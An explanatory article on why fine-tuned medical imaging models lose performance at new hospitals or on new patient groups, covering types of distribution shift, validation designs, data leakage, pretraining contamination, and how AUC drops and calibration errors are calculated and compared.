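# Fine-tuned models at new hospitals and on new diseases: measuring, explaining and reporting the loss of performance

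## Why a fine-tuned model can do worse on data from elsewhere

A fine-tuned model is a machine-learning model trained first on a large, broad collection of data and then on a smaller collection for one task. It often does well on new cases from the source of the smaller collection and worse on cases from elsewhere. In medicine, "elsewhere" usually means another hospital, but it can also mean another country, another age group, or a disease that was rare in the training data. Distribution shift means any difference between a model's training data and the data people use it on.

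The effect also occurs outside medicine. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The network classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but only 82% of the pictures in STL, a separate set with almost the same categories. The new CIFAR-10 pictures are in-distribution because they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, while the STL pictures are out-of-distribution.

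### One classifier, two hospitals

Suppose developers at hospital A want software that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. They have a few thousand X-rays labeled with diagnoses, which is not much for training a large network from scratch. So they start from a foundation model, a large pretrained model intended for adaptation to many tasks. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) describes one such model, RAD-DINO, which was pretrained on 838,000 chest X-rays without the radiologists' written reports. RAD-DINO is an encoder, a network that turns an X-ray into a list of 768 numbers, called features. None of these features is a diagnosis, so the developers still have to train a small final layer, the head, to learn which combination of features goes with pneumonia.

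Linear probing trains only that head and leaves the encoder unchanged. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and trains the encoder and head together, so the features change to suit hospital A's cases. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) adapted RAD-DINO to a task with five labels. Linear probing adjusted about 3,800 weights, full fine-tuning adjusted all 86.6 million, and partial fine-tuning, which retrains only the encoder's last block and the head, adjusted about 7.1 million.

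Fine-tuning usually gives the better score at hospital A, which is why developers use it. It may also distort features that would have been useful at hospital B, as Kumar and colleagues argue, but hospital B is difficult for a model however its developers adapted it.

### What is different at hospital B

Now hospital B installs the classifier. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) sorts the ways the hospital's data might differ from the training data into five types. Machine-learning researchers mostly use broader terms, which are in the last column.

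| What differs at B | Example | Name in medical imaging | Broader type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and protocol | Another detector, other contrast settings | Acquisition shift | Covariate shift, with a proviso |
| Patients | Older, or more often in intensive care | Population shift | Covariate shift |
| Prevalence | Pneumonia in 2% of patients instead of 20% | Prevalence shift | Prevalence shift |
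| Labelling practice | Radiologists at B do not call a faint shadow pneumonia | Annotation shift | Concept shift |
| Relation between findings and diagnosis | The same disease looks different in children | Manifestation shift | Concept shift |

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but an image that meant a 30% chance of pneumonia at A still means a 30% chance at B. Castro and colleagues treat a pure change of population as harmless in principle, provided that the training cases covered the whole range of the new ones and the model was flexible enough to learn the true relation. Neither condition can be relied on in practice. B may have many patients of a kind that A rarely X-rayed. The model may also have learned to recognize something easier than the disease. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography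 Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe this risk in MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset of intensive-care X-rays from Boston. Breathing tubes and chest drains are often visible in the images, and a network can come to treat a tube as a sign of the illness. Patients at an outpatient clinic don't have these tubes, so a network that relies on them can miss pneumonia there.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, also count a change of scanner as covariate shift because it alters how the image looks. This holds only if the new scanner records the same information. If B's images are coarse enough to hide a small nodule, a clear-looking lung is weaker evidence of health at B than at A, so the relation between image and diagnosis also changes. Scanners can differ within one hospital too. PadChest, a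 dataset from a single Spanish hospital, contains X-rays from two scanners, which account for about 40% and 60% of the images.

In a prevalence shift, the share of patients who have the disease changes, but ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. In Rafferty and Rajan's versions of four public datasets, collapsed lung accounts for about 10% of the labels in CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, and about 0.2% of those in PadChest. Some such gaps reflect the patients, and others reflect how people selected the images. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports another large gap: 36 of the 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

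Suppose the pneumonia classifier flags 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. At hospital A, 200 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, so the classifier correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 80, and about 69% of its flags are right. At hospital B, only 20 of every 1,000 have it, so the classifier correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 98. About 16% of its flags are now right, even though it is just as good as before at telling patients with pneumonia from those without it.

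When prevalence changes, so does the probability of pneumonia given the same image, which sounds like concept shift. Prevalence shift is worth naming separately because, if nothing else has changed, knowing the new prevalence is enough to correct for it. Concept shift is best kept for changes in the relation between image and diagnosis that a new prevalence cannot account for.

The most ordinary reason a model does worse on data from elsewhere is that the images there were labelled differently. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared the labels in a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with other people's labels for the same images. They measured agreement with F1, a score that reaches 100% only when two sets of positive labels coincide. For pneumonia it was as low as 10%. They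 also trained networks on separate datasets and tested each one on the others. The networks recognised enlarged hearts well across datasets. But when transferred between the NIH data and PadChest, they tended to rank X-rays labelled "infiltration", a loose term for a hazy patch in the lung, below X-rays without that label.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the labels, not the images, stop these models from generalising. They argue that a change in the images alone should not have left the models working well on more than half of the findings and erratically on the rest. This argument is suggestive but hardly conclusive, since a new scanner could easily blur a faint finding and spare a large one like an enlarged heart. The disagreement over labels is harder to dispute, and it means that a classifier's score at hospital A partly measures how well it imitates that hospital's labellers.

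The disease itself can also look different. Inácio and colleagues give the example of children, whose chest anatomy differs from adults' and in whom several findings look different on an X-ray. Castro and colleagues offer no general solution for either kind of concept shift. A hospital may have to relabel some of its images if labelling differs, and correcting for differences in how a disease appears requires strong assumptions about what has changed.

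In practice, a move from A to B tends to bring several of these differences at once, as *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) notes of shifts in general. Which ones occur matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction meant for a change in prevalence can drastically worsen a model's probabilities if the images changed instead. The names for these differences also vary somewhat. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, for example, uses "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs, even if their relation to the outcome changes too.

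### What the test scores mean

To find out how well the classifier works, someone has to test it on cases that played no part in its training. Internal validation uses held-out cases from hospital A. External validation uses cases from an institution or dataset that supplied no training data. Collins, Moons and colleagues point out in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a guideline for reporting prediction models, that the word "validation" can be confusing because machine-learning researchers also say "validation data" for the cases they use to tune a model. Those cases cannot also be used to test it.

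*Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) reports only internal validation. A fine-tuned chest X-ray foundation model beat a combination of five networks pretrained on everyday photographs, but every X-ray came from one public dataset. The result may well be right for that dataset, but it is no evidence of how the models would perform at another hospital. According to the paper, clinical use would still require external validation.

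Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves unflagged. Both were 90% in the arithmetic above. Both depend on the threshold, the predicted probability above which the model raises a flag, and a threshold that works well at one hospital can work badly at another. Rafferty and Rajan trained a conventional network, DenseNet161, on the Stanford X-rays, fixed its thresholds there, and then ran it on the Boston X-rays. Averaged over six labels, sensitivity rose from 0.71 to 0.93 while specificity fell from 0.72 to 0.24. The rise in sensitivity would look like an improvement on its own, but the network was flagging most people, ill or well.

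AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same DenseNet161 had an AUC of 0.85 at Stanford but 0.56 in Boston, so a badly placed threshold was not its only problem. Fine-tuned foundation models also do worse on data from elsewhere. After Inácio and colleagues fully fine-tuned RAD-DINO on adult X-rays, its AUC was 0.93 on held-out adults and 0.79 on children from a different dataset.

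A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match the observed frequencies. For example, of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, show this with a regression model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. On 38,642 new patients its AUC was 0.81, but where it predicted risks above 0.3, the observed risks were 0.05 to 0.3 lower. They advise researchers to expect some miscalibration in any external validation.

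A change in prevalence alone can worsen some of these measures and leave others unchanged. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and then varied the class proportions in the test cases until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally worsened as the proportions moved away from those in development, and thresholds tuned beforehand were no longer the best ones. AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it did not reveal the problem. Two papers testing the same model at the same hospital could therefore reach different conclusions about whether it lost performance if one reported AUC and the other calibration.

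### How large, why, and compared with what

A hospital considering somebody else's model would want to know how large the performance drop is (the internal score minus the external one, on a stated metric), what causes it, and whether one paper's drop is comparable with another's. Drops are hard to compare when the tests differ in more than the model. DenseNet161 lost 0.29 of AUC between Stanford and Boston, and the fine-tuned RAD-DINO, a foundation model, lost 0.14 between adults and children. Because the two tests used different labels, patients and images, these numbers don't show how much of the difference between the drops is due to the models, or that the foundation model is about twice as robust.

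Most of the evidence on these questions is medical, because medical researchers have tested the same kind of model at many sites. Much of it does not concern fine-tuned foundation models, though. Cohen and colleagues and Rafferty and Rajan tested conventional convolutional networks, and the heart-attack model of Riley and colleagues is a regression equation with eight predictors. Such results are good evidence that new patients and new scanners can make a prediction model perform worse, but they do not show whether fine-tuning adds to the loss or reduces it. To find out, researchers have to adapt the same pretrained model in more than one way and test every version on the same outside cases, as Inácio and colleagues did.

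## How a test on new data is designed

The measured drop in performance depends on how researchers picked the cases for both the internal and the external test. If the internal test is too easy, the drop looks too large, and it looks too small if the "external" cases are not really external. The designs below run roughly from least to most demanding.

### Splits within one source

In a random split, developers shuffle their images and set some aside for testing. This works if every image comes from a different patient, but in medicine one patient often supplies many. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited the public brain MRI collections that most tumour classifiers are trained on. One source of these collections has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If a random fifth of those slices goes into the test set, the chance that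 a typical test slice has none of the patient's other 12 slices in the training set is about 0.2 to the twelfth power, or four in a billion. A high score could therefore come from recognizing patients rather than tumours.

Bussola and colleagues ran an experiment on microscope slides cut into small tiles. Placing tiles from the same patient in both the training and test data inflated performance by up to 41 percentage points. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

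A patient-level split puts all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set. If the data come from one hospital, the test can show that a model works on new patients there, but not that it works at another hospital, because the same scanners and labellers were used for both sets. A multicentre study in which every hospital has patients in both sets still tests the model only on new patients at hospitals it was trained on.

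Developers can also train a model on data from one period and test it on data from a later one. This can show whether the model still performs well after a hospital gets a new scanner or starts receiving different referrals, but it tests only the changes that occurred at that hospital. Developers have to remove returning patients from the later set, and they need dates, which anonymized collections often lack. In *Cyst-X*, Pan, Durak and colleagues (2025) gathered pancreas scans made between 2004 and 2024 but could not properly test for change over time because of anonymization rules.

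### One held-out hospital

The simplest external validation is to train a model on data from one or more hospitals and test it on data from another. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with fixed splits for studying distribution shift, gave machine-learning researchers a standard version of this test. Its Camelyon17 dataset contains small image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Three hospitals supply the training patches, a fourth the validation patches and a fifth the test patches. The tissue slides came from a competition in which the training and test sets each included slides from all five hospitals.

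*WILDS* chose as its test hospital the one whose patches looked most unlike the rest. It also included equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, which removes prevalence shift. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of a deliberately large change in appearance. Scores at the validation and test hospitals differed enough that *WILDS* warns that the choice of hospital can significantly affect performance.

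The internal test set also weakens the comparison, because it shares its slides with the training set. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores, reports 302,436 training patches from 30 slides, 33,560 in-distribution test patches from the same 30 slides, and 85,054 out-of-distribution patches from ten slides at another hospital. The in-distribution score therefore comes from a random split of patches, and the gap between the two scores includes the effect of new patients as well as that of a new hospital. The out-of-distribution sample is also smaller than its patch count suggests, since it covers only ten slides.

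Researchers still use this dataset, but not always with the original split. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) trained on two of the three training hospitals and used the third for its "in-distribution" results. The third hospital supplied no training data, so it would normally count as external, and a drop in performance measured from its results is not comparable with one measured using the original split.

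Newer benchmarks are stricter or broader. The training, validation and test sets of CleanSlide, a pathology benchmark in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), have no patients or hospitals in common. In *nnFoundation*, Ulrich Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) tested two foundation models for three-dimensional scans on more than a hundred datasets. Seven of these introduce a distribution shift, and the team used another 29 for external validation.

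### Leaving out each centre in turn

With data from several hospitals, researchers can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Pan and colleagues did this with Cyst-X, a dataset of MRI scans from 764 patients at seven centres in the United States, Turkey and the Netherlands. The main task is to tell high-risk from low-risk cases of a type of pancreatic cyst that can turn into cancer. They trained their network, DenseNet-121, from scratch, so the results concern the change of hospital and not fine-tuning. In each round, they used a fifth of the patients from the six training centres to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold.

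For comparison, they also ran five-fold cross-validation. This divides the patients into five groups, each with a share of every centre's patients, and tests each group on a model trained without it. On T1-weighted scans, one of the two MRI types in the dataset, the AUC over all patients was 0.71 in this internal test and 0.67 when each patient's centre was left out. The results for the individual centres varied much more:

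| Centre left out | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 79 | 23 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.84 |
| Mayo Clinic Florida | 42 | 63 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 |
| Northwestern University | 126 | 17 | 0.59 | 0.47–0.72 |
| Allegheny Health Network | 11 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.21–0.92 |
| Mayo Clinic Arizona | 10 | 14 | 0.60 | 0.34–0.83 |
| Istanbul University | 48 | 13 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.90 |
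| Erasmus Medical Center | 23 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.34–0.72 |

The researchers would have found no loss if they had held out only Istanbul, and a model close to guessing if they had held out only Erasmus. But the intervals all overlap, so the table is poor evidence about which centres are hard. Allegheny had only 15 patients, so its result is compatible with nearly any level of performance, and on the other type of scan, T2-weighted, it had the highest AUC of the seven centres, 0.88.

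Each row also describes a different model. Leaving out Northwestern removes 143 of the 488 patients, while leaving out Allegheny removes 15, so Northwestern's low score may come partly from having less data to train on. The design evaluates a way of training, and a hospital would not necessarily install any of the seven models. The results also provide limited evidence about an eighth hospital, which might not share the seven hospitals' protocol for outlining the pancreas or their definitions of risk.

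The size of the loss also depends on the task. Pan and colleagues trained another network to outline the pancreas on the same scans. The overlap between its outlines and the radiologists' was 86.8% in the internal test and 86.3% at left-out centres.

### Pooled and centre-averaged AUC

There are two common ways to turn seven centres' results into one number. The centre-averaged AUC is the mean of the seven separate AUCs. The pooled AUC puts all the patients into one list and calculates a single AUC, so it also compares patients at one hospital with patients at another. The two can differ a lot, as an invented example with two models and eight patients each shows:

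| | Scores of patients with the disease | Scores of patients without it | AUC within the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, hospital P | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| Model 1, hospital Q | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 |
| Model 2, hospital R | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model 2, hospital S | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks the patients perfectly within each hospital, but its scores run higher at P than at Q, so P's two healthy patients rank above Q's two ill ones in the pooled list. Of the 16 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the model ranks 12 correctly, so its pooled AUC is 0.75.

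Model 2 gives every patient at R the same high score and every patient at S the same low one, so it does not separate ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital. Since most of R's patients are ill and most of S's are not, it still ranks nine of the 16 pairs correctly and only one wrongly. The other six are ties, which count half, so its pooled AUC is also 0.75.

The centre-averaged figure matters most to a doctor deciding which of their own patients to examine first, and it clearly separates these models (1 against 0.5). The pooled figure matters if several hospitals share one threshold, and a shared threshold would work badly with model 1.

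Both effects could occur in Cyst-X. Among the cyst patients with T1-weighted scans, 12% at Northwestern were high-risk, compared with 58% at Mayo Clinic Arizona, so a network could raise its pooled AUC just by recognizing the centre. Pan and colleagues checked for this with a regression that included the centre, and the network's score still predicted high risk.

The opposite effect appeared in a broader version of the task, which adds patients without this type of cyst. The researchers also tried federated learning here, in which centres share a model's weights but not their scans. On T2-weighted scans, one federated version had almost the same centre-averaged AUC as ordinary training (0.710 and 0.712) but a far lower pooled AUC (0.62 and 0.77). The pooled AUC was lower largely because the seven models, one for each left-out centre, gave scores on different scales. Rescaling each model's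 scores using only its own validation patients raised the pooled AUC to 0.78.

Whether the AUC drops at all depends on how it is summarised. For ordinary training on the same task and scans, the mean AUC of the five internal folds was 0.813 and the pooled external AUC was 0.775, a drop of 0.038. The drop shrinks to 0.007 when both AUCs are pooled, and when both are averaged over centres, the AUC rises from 0.686 internally to 0.712 externally. This rise is probably at least partly an artefact. In the internal test, five models with different scales scored each centre's patients, which can lower the AUC within a centre. In the external test, one model scored all the patients of a left-out centre.

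### Every site against every other

The most demanding design trains a separate model at each site and tests it there and at every other site. Seven sites would give seven internal tests and 42 external ones. Cohen and colleagues came close to this design in their X-ray tests, using datasets in place of sites.

A full matrix tests each hospital's model at every hospital. Unlike leaving out one centre at a time, it can distinguish a hospital where every outside model does badly from one whose own model does badly elsewhere. It also provides a local model at each site as a baseline. An outside model's score of 0.70 at hospital B is a much larger shortfall if a model trained on B's own patients scores 0.85 than if it scores 0.71.

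The matrix design requires every site to have enough patients to train a model. Allegheny, with four high-risk patients, could not usefully take part. The requirement is easier to meet in intensive care, where the public databases MIMIC and eICU are large. Because each model learns from a single site, a matrix may also make transfer look worse than it would be for a model trained on several sites together.

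### Patients and images on both sides

Even a strict design fails if the test cases have leaked into the training data. Vangala and colleagues shrank each brain image to a small grid and looked for pairs with almost identical pixels. In Nickparvar, the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 official test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Nickparvar also contains 83% of the images in SARTAJ, one of its sources, so SARTAJ is not an external test for models trained on Nickparvar, although it can look like one. After the researchers removed the overlap, 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images were left.

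They then trained nine networks, most of them pretrained and fine-tuned, and tested them with and without the 460 duplicates. Balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each class averaged over the classes, was 0.009 higher without the duplicates. This small difference does not show that the leak was harmless, because the remaining images had other problems. For 96% of the 201 test images that the researchers could trace to a patient, the training set contained another slice from the same patient. The healthy scans also came from a different source than most of the tumour scans. A classifier given only properties of the image file, such as its size and compression settings, distinguished tumour from healthy scans with a balanced accuracy of 0.96.

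Zhang and colleagues found leaks of a similar size in the data for pathology models that answer questions about microscope slides. These models use a frozen image encoder and a language model trained on its output. Most of the slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive whose slide codes identify the patient and the hospital. Every patient in one popular test set, WSI-VQA, also appears in the training data of another benchmark, WSI-Bench. WSI-VQA's own training set shares no patients with its test set, but it includes all the same hospitals, so this split can't measure performance at new hospitals.

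To test whether leakage raises scores, researchers ran one published model on a test set that included both patients it had seen in training and patients it had not. It scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher on the patients it had seen. It is plausible that leakage raises scores, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The largest gap, 7.5 points, depends on only 14 unseen cases, and one more correct answer among them would have nearly closed it. The four subsets in the comparison also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

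### Choosing a model on the external data

Suppose developers train ten versions of the pneumonia classifier at hospital A, test them all at hospital B, and report the one that does best there. B is no longer a fair test, even though none of the ten trained on its X-rays, because some of the winner's lead will be luck with those particular patients. B has in effect become validation data in the machine-learning sense, which Collins and colleagues distinguish from test data.

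Test data can influence a model through the choice of architecture. Pan and colleagues kept each left-out centre out of training and threshold setting. But they chose DenseNet-121 because it did best of four networks in cross-validation on patients from all seven centres, and those same patients then served as the external test. With only four candidates, the advantage this gave the model is probably small. To avoid it, they would have had to repeat the choice in each round without the left-out centre.

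The usual protection is to set aside separate data for such choices. The fourth hospital in the Camelyon17 split serves this purpose. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues made their design decisions on nine datasets that they did not use in their main results. Even with this protection, a field can gradually fit its methods to a public test set, because each new paper can build on methods that scored well before. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping part of each benchmark private and limiting how often anyone can submit a model.

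### A foundation model that has already seen the hospital

A fine-tuned model's pretraining data may include images from the test hospital, a problem that models trained from scratch don't have. For example, developers at hospital A may never have used an X-ray from hospital B, but the foundation model they started from may have been pretrained on thousands of them. A test at B is then not external validation. Even if the pretraining used no diagnoses, it shaped the model's features to B's scanners and patients.

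Outsiders often cannot check for this because developers generally do not disclose their pretraining data, so Zhang and colleagues left encoder pretraining out of their audit. They propose testing indirectly whether a simple classifier can identify the patient or hospital from the frozen features. A positive result would be only weak evidence, since features that capture stain colour could identify the hospital even if the encoder had not trained on any of its slides.

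*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing 20 frozen encoders on small tiles of tissue. An encoder scores well if its features are more similar for the same tissue from different sources than for different tissues from the same source. The top encoder, Midnight-12k, was pretrained only on TCGA. It scored 0.82 on tiles from TCGA and 0.60 on tiles from elsewhere, a difference that the paper converts to a 2.5-fold improvement in the underlying ratio of distances. Midnight-12k still led when the TCGA tiles were excluded, so the paper concludes that the overlap between pretraining and test data increased its advantage but did not create it.

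The amplification is also less certain than that suggests. Virchow and Virchow2, two encoders that the paper does not list as exposed to TCGA, also improved on the TCGA tiles, by a factor of about 1.45, so those tiles were probably easier for all the encoders. Phikon, which like Midnight-12k was pretrained only on public TCGA slides, improved by a factor of only 1.35. If exposure reliably helped, Phikon should have improved more than the Virchow models. The score also describes features rather than diagnoses, so it cannot be converted into AUC points.

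Training on a dataset does not guarantee that a model will outperform others on it either. Ulrich Harsy and colleagues compared their model with an earlier one, Merlin, at writing radiology reports for a dataset that Merlin had trained on. Their model scored 0.172 and Merlin 0.170 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the real reports.

It is safest to test at hospitals that are absent from the pretraining data, but this requires a complete list of the data's sources. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* treats two outside pathology collections, CPTAC and BCNB, as free of contamination because they share no patient or hospital with the training collections that Zhang and colleagues audited. The audit did not cover the encoders' pretraining data. Using a hospital's private scans does not guarantee that they are new to the model, since about 61% of the 2.1 million scans used to pretrain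 the nnFoundation models came from partnerships with academic medical centres.

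## How the size of a performance drop is calculated

Two researchers with the same internal and external scores can still report very different drops. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, from scratch to recognize adults with type 2 diabetes from eight facts such as age, body mass index and smoking. Their 15,685 training cases came from NHANES, a US survey with physical examinations and blood tests. Their external cases were almost 1.3 million respondents to BRFSS, a US telephone survey. The AUC was 0.794 in the internal test and 0.717 in the external one, which gives at least four "drops":

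| Way of stating the drop | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.794 − 0.717 | 0.077 |
| Relative | 0.077 / 0.794 | 9.7% |
| Share of the discrimination above chance | 0.077 / (0.794 − 0.5) | 26% |
| Increase in wrongly ranked pairs | (0.283 − 0.206) / 0.206 | 37% |

The absolute drop is the easiest to interpret. Out of 100 pairs of people, each with one person who has diabetes and one who doesn't, the model ranks about eight fewer correctly on the telephone survey. The absolute drop is also the natural figure for comparing several models on the same two tests. The relative drop is much less useful because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not 0. A model that fell from 0.794 to guessing would show a relative drop of only 37%.

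Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model*, avoid this problem by counting only the part of the AUC above 0.5:

change in discrimination = (external AUC − internal AUC) / (internal AUC − 0.5)

In their example, a fall in AUC from 0.70 to 0.60 is a 50% loss. The formula helps when the tasks differ in difficulty, since a drop of 0.10 matters more for a model that started at 0.70 than for one that started at 0.95. It becomes erratic when the internal AUC is close to 0.5. For example, a fall from 0.55 to 0.50 is a 100% loss, even though the model had almost no discrimination to begin with.

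Mixing the formulas can reverse a comparison. Retel Helmrich and colleagues applied their formula to regression models that predict recovery from brain injury, and found a median loss of 18% among models whose development they judged to be at high risk of bias. By the same formula, the diabetes model of Pall and colleagues lost 26%, which is more than that median, but the 9.7% that Pall and colleagues reported makes its loss look smaller.

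The internal score also needs checking, because the size of the drop depends on it. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* reports a small regression model for dialysis patients. Its AUC was 0.723 on the patients used to build it, 0.701 after correction for the advantage of testing on those same patients, and 0.601 when the researchers held out each of four centres in turn. The drop is 0.122 from 0.723 and 0.100 from 0.701. Only 0.701 is a fair starting point, because a score on the training patients is not internal validation.

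### Accuracy and the majority class

The accuracy, or share of correct answers, expected from guessing varies between tasks. In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) asked two models to sort small images of bowel tissue into nine types. The models were Gemma 3, a general model that accepts images and text, and MedGemma, a version that its developers fine-tuned on medical data. The researchers did not train either model on this task.

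Between the first collection of images and the second, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 40.6% to 35.2% and Gemma 3's from 35.5% to 30.9%, drops of 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points. Their error rates rose by factors of only 1.09 and 1.07, because both models were already wrong most of the time. The losses are proportionally larger when accuracy is compared with that of always naming the most common tissue, which would have been right 14.3% of the time on the first collection and 18.6% on the second. MedGemma's lead over that strategy shrank from 26.3 points to 16.6, so it kept 63% of its lead, while Gemma 3 kept 58%.

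That last result is low partly because the majority-class baseline changed between the two collections. A random choice among nine types is right 11.1% of the time on both, and with that as the baseline, MedGemma kept 0.82. The majority-class baseline is useful for deciding whether a model is worth using on a particular collection, but it is a poor choice for judging how much the model itself deteriorated, because it changes with the class mix.

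Neither model had trained on the first collection, so neither figure measures a loss from fine-tuning on it. One institution also contributed to both collections, so the test does not represent a complete change of hospital.

### Compared with which model?

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) defines two losses for a model trained at a source hospital and tested at a target hospital. The model-specific generalisability loss is the model's AUC at the target minus its AUC at the source. This is the absolute drop with the sign reversed, so a negative number means the model did worse at the target. The comparative generalisability loss is the model's AUC at the target minus the best AUC that any candidate outside model achieved there. The best candidate scores zero and the others score below zero.

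A third comparison is with a local model. The three comparisons can disagree. In an invented example, models X and Y come from hospital A, and the local model comes from hospital B.

| Model | AUC at A | AUC at B | Model-specific loss | Comparative loss | Gap to local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Y | 0.82 | 0.79 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Local | not tested | 0.84 | none | none | 0 |

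X is the better model at B, even though Y has the smaller drop. The model-specific loss is useful to a hospital that has only a developer's published score and wants to know how much lower to expect the score to be there. The comparative loss is for choosing among outside models. Adding one excellent candidate worsens every other model's figure, so comparative losses can't be compared between papers that included different candidates.

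The gap between the outside model and B's local model helps B decide whether to install an outside model. Here B would do best with its own model if it has enough patients to train one. In intensive care, Bohlen and colleagues found that more complex models required more patients. For a foundation model, the most informative local model is the same pretrained network fine-tuned on B's cases. Both versions then share the same pretraining, so the gap reflects where the fine-tuning cases came from and how many there were.

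### Predicted risks that are too high or too low

AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a regression model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would give a woman who almost certainly had cancer an estimated risk below 1%, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

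Two numbers summarise this kind of error. Both use the logit of a probability p, which is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Researchers take the external patients' predicted risks and actual outcomes and fit two equations:

logit(actual risk) = a + logit(predicted risk)

logit(actual risk) = c + b × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration intercept, a, is ideally 0. A positive intercept means that the predicted risks are too low on average, and a negative one means that they are too high. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 in an external test on 894 women. Since e to the power 0.81 is about 2.25, the actual odds of cancer were about 2.25 times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%.

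The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and c is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so its predicted risks had about the right spread, although they were too low.

Some papers report c from the second equation as the "calibration intercept", but c equals a only if the slope is exactly 1, so papers have to state which equation they used. Subtracting an external slope from an internal one can also mislead, because the ideal slope is 1 and a higher slope is not always better. A slope that moves from 0.9 to 1.1 is still 0.1 away from the ideal.

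A model's calibration can vary between hospitals even when its AUC does not. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports a model whose AUC and calibration slope varied no more between hospitals than sampling error would produce. However, about 83% of the variation in the calibration intercept was beyond sampling error, mostly because of one small hospital. The average intercept was 0.04, close to the ideal value of 0, but this average does not show how poorly calibrated the model was at that hospital.

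The dialysis model is more troubling because AUC alone would have shown no loss at either held-out centre. Its AUC was 0.789 at one and 0.773 at the other, both higher than in development. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.149 at the first and 0.216 at the second, and a lower score is better. A difference in prevalence can also change the Brier score, so we can't tell from the score alone what differs between the centres.

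### A threshold carried over from the first site

Developers usually use their own data to choose the threshold at which a model raises a flag. In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to detect cases of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that are severe enough for a referral. They chose a threshold of about 0.27 using validation images from one public dataset, APTOS, and applied it unchanged to 1,744 images from another, Messidor-2.

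| | APTOS test images | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.976 | 0.861 |
| Sensitivity | 0.946 | 0.415 |
| Specificity | 0.925 | 0.985 |
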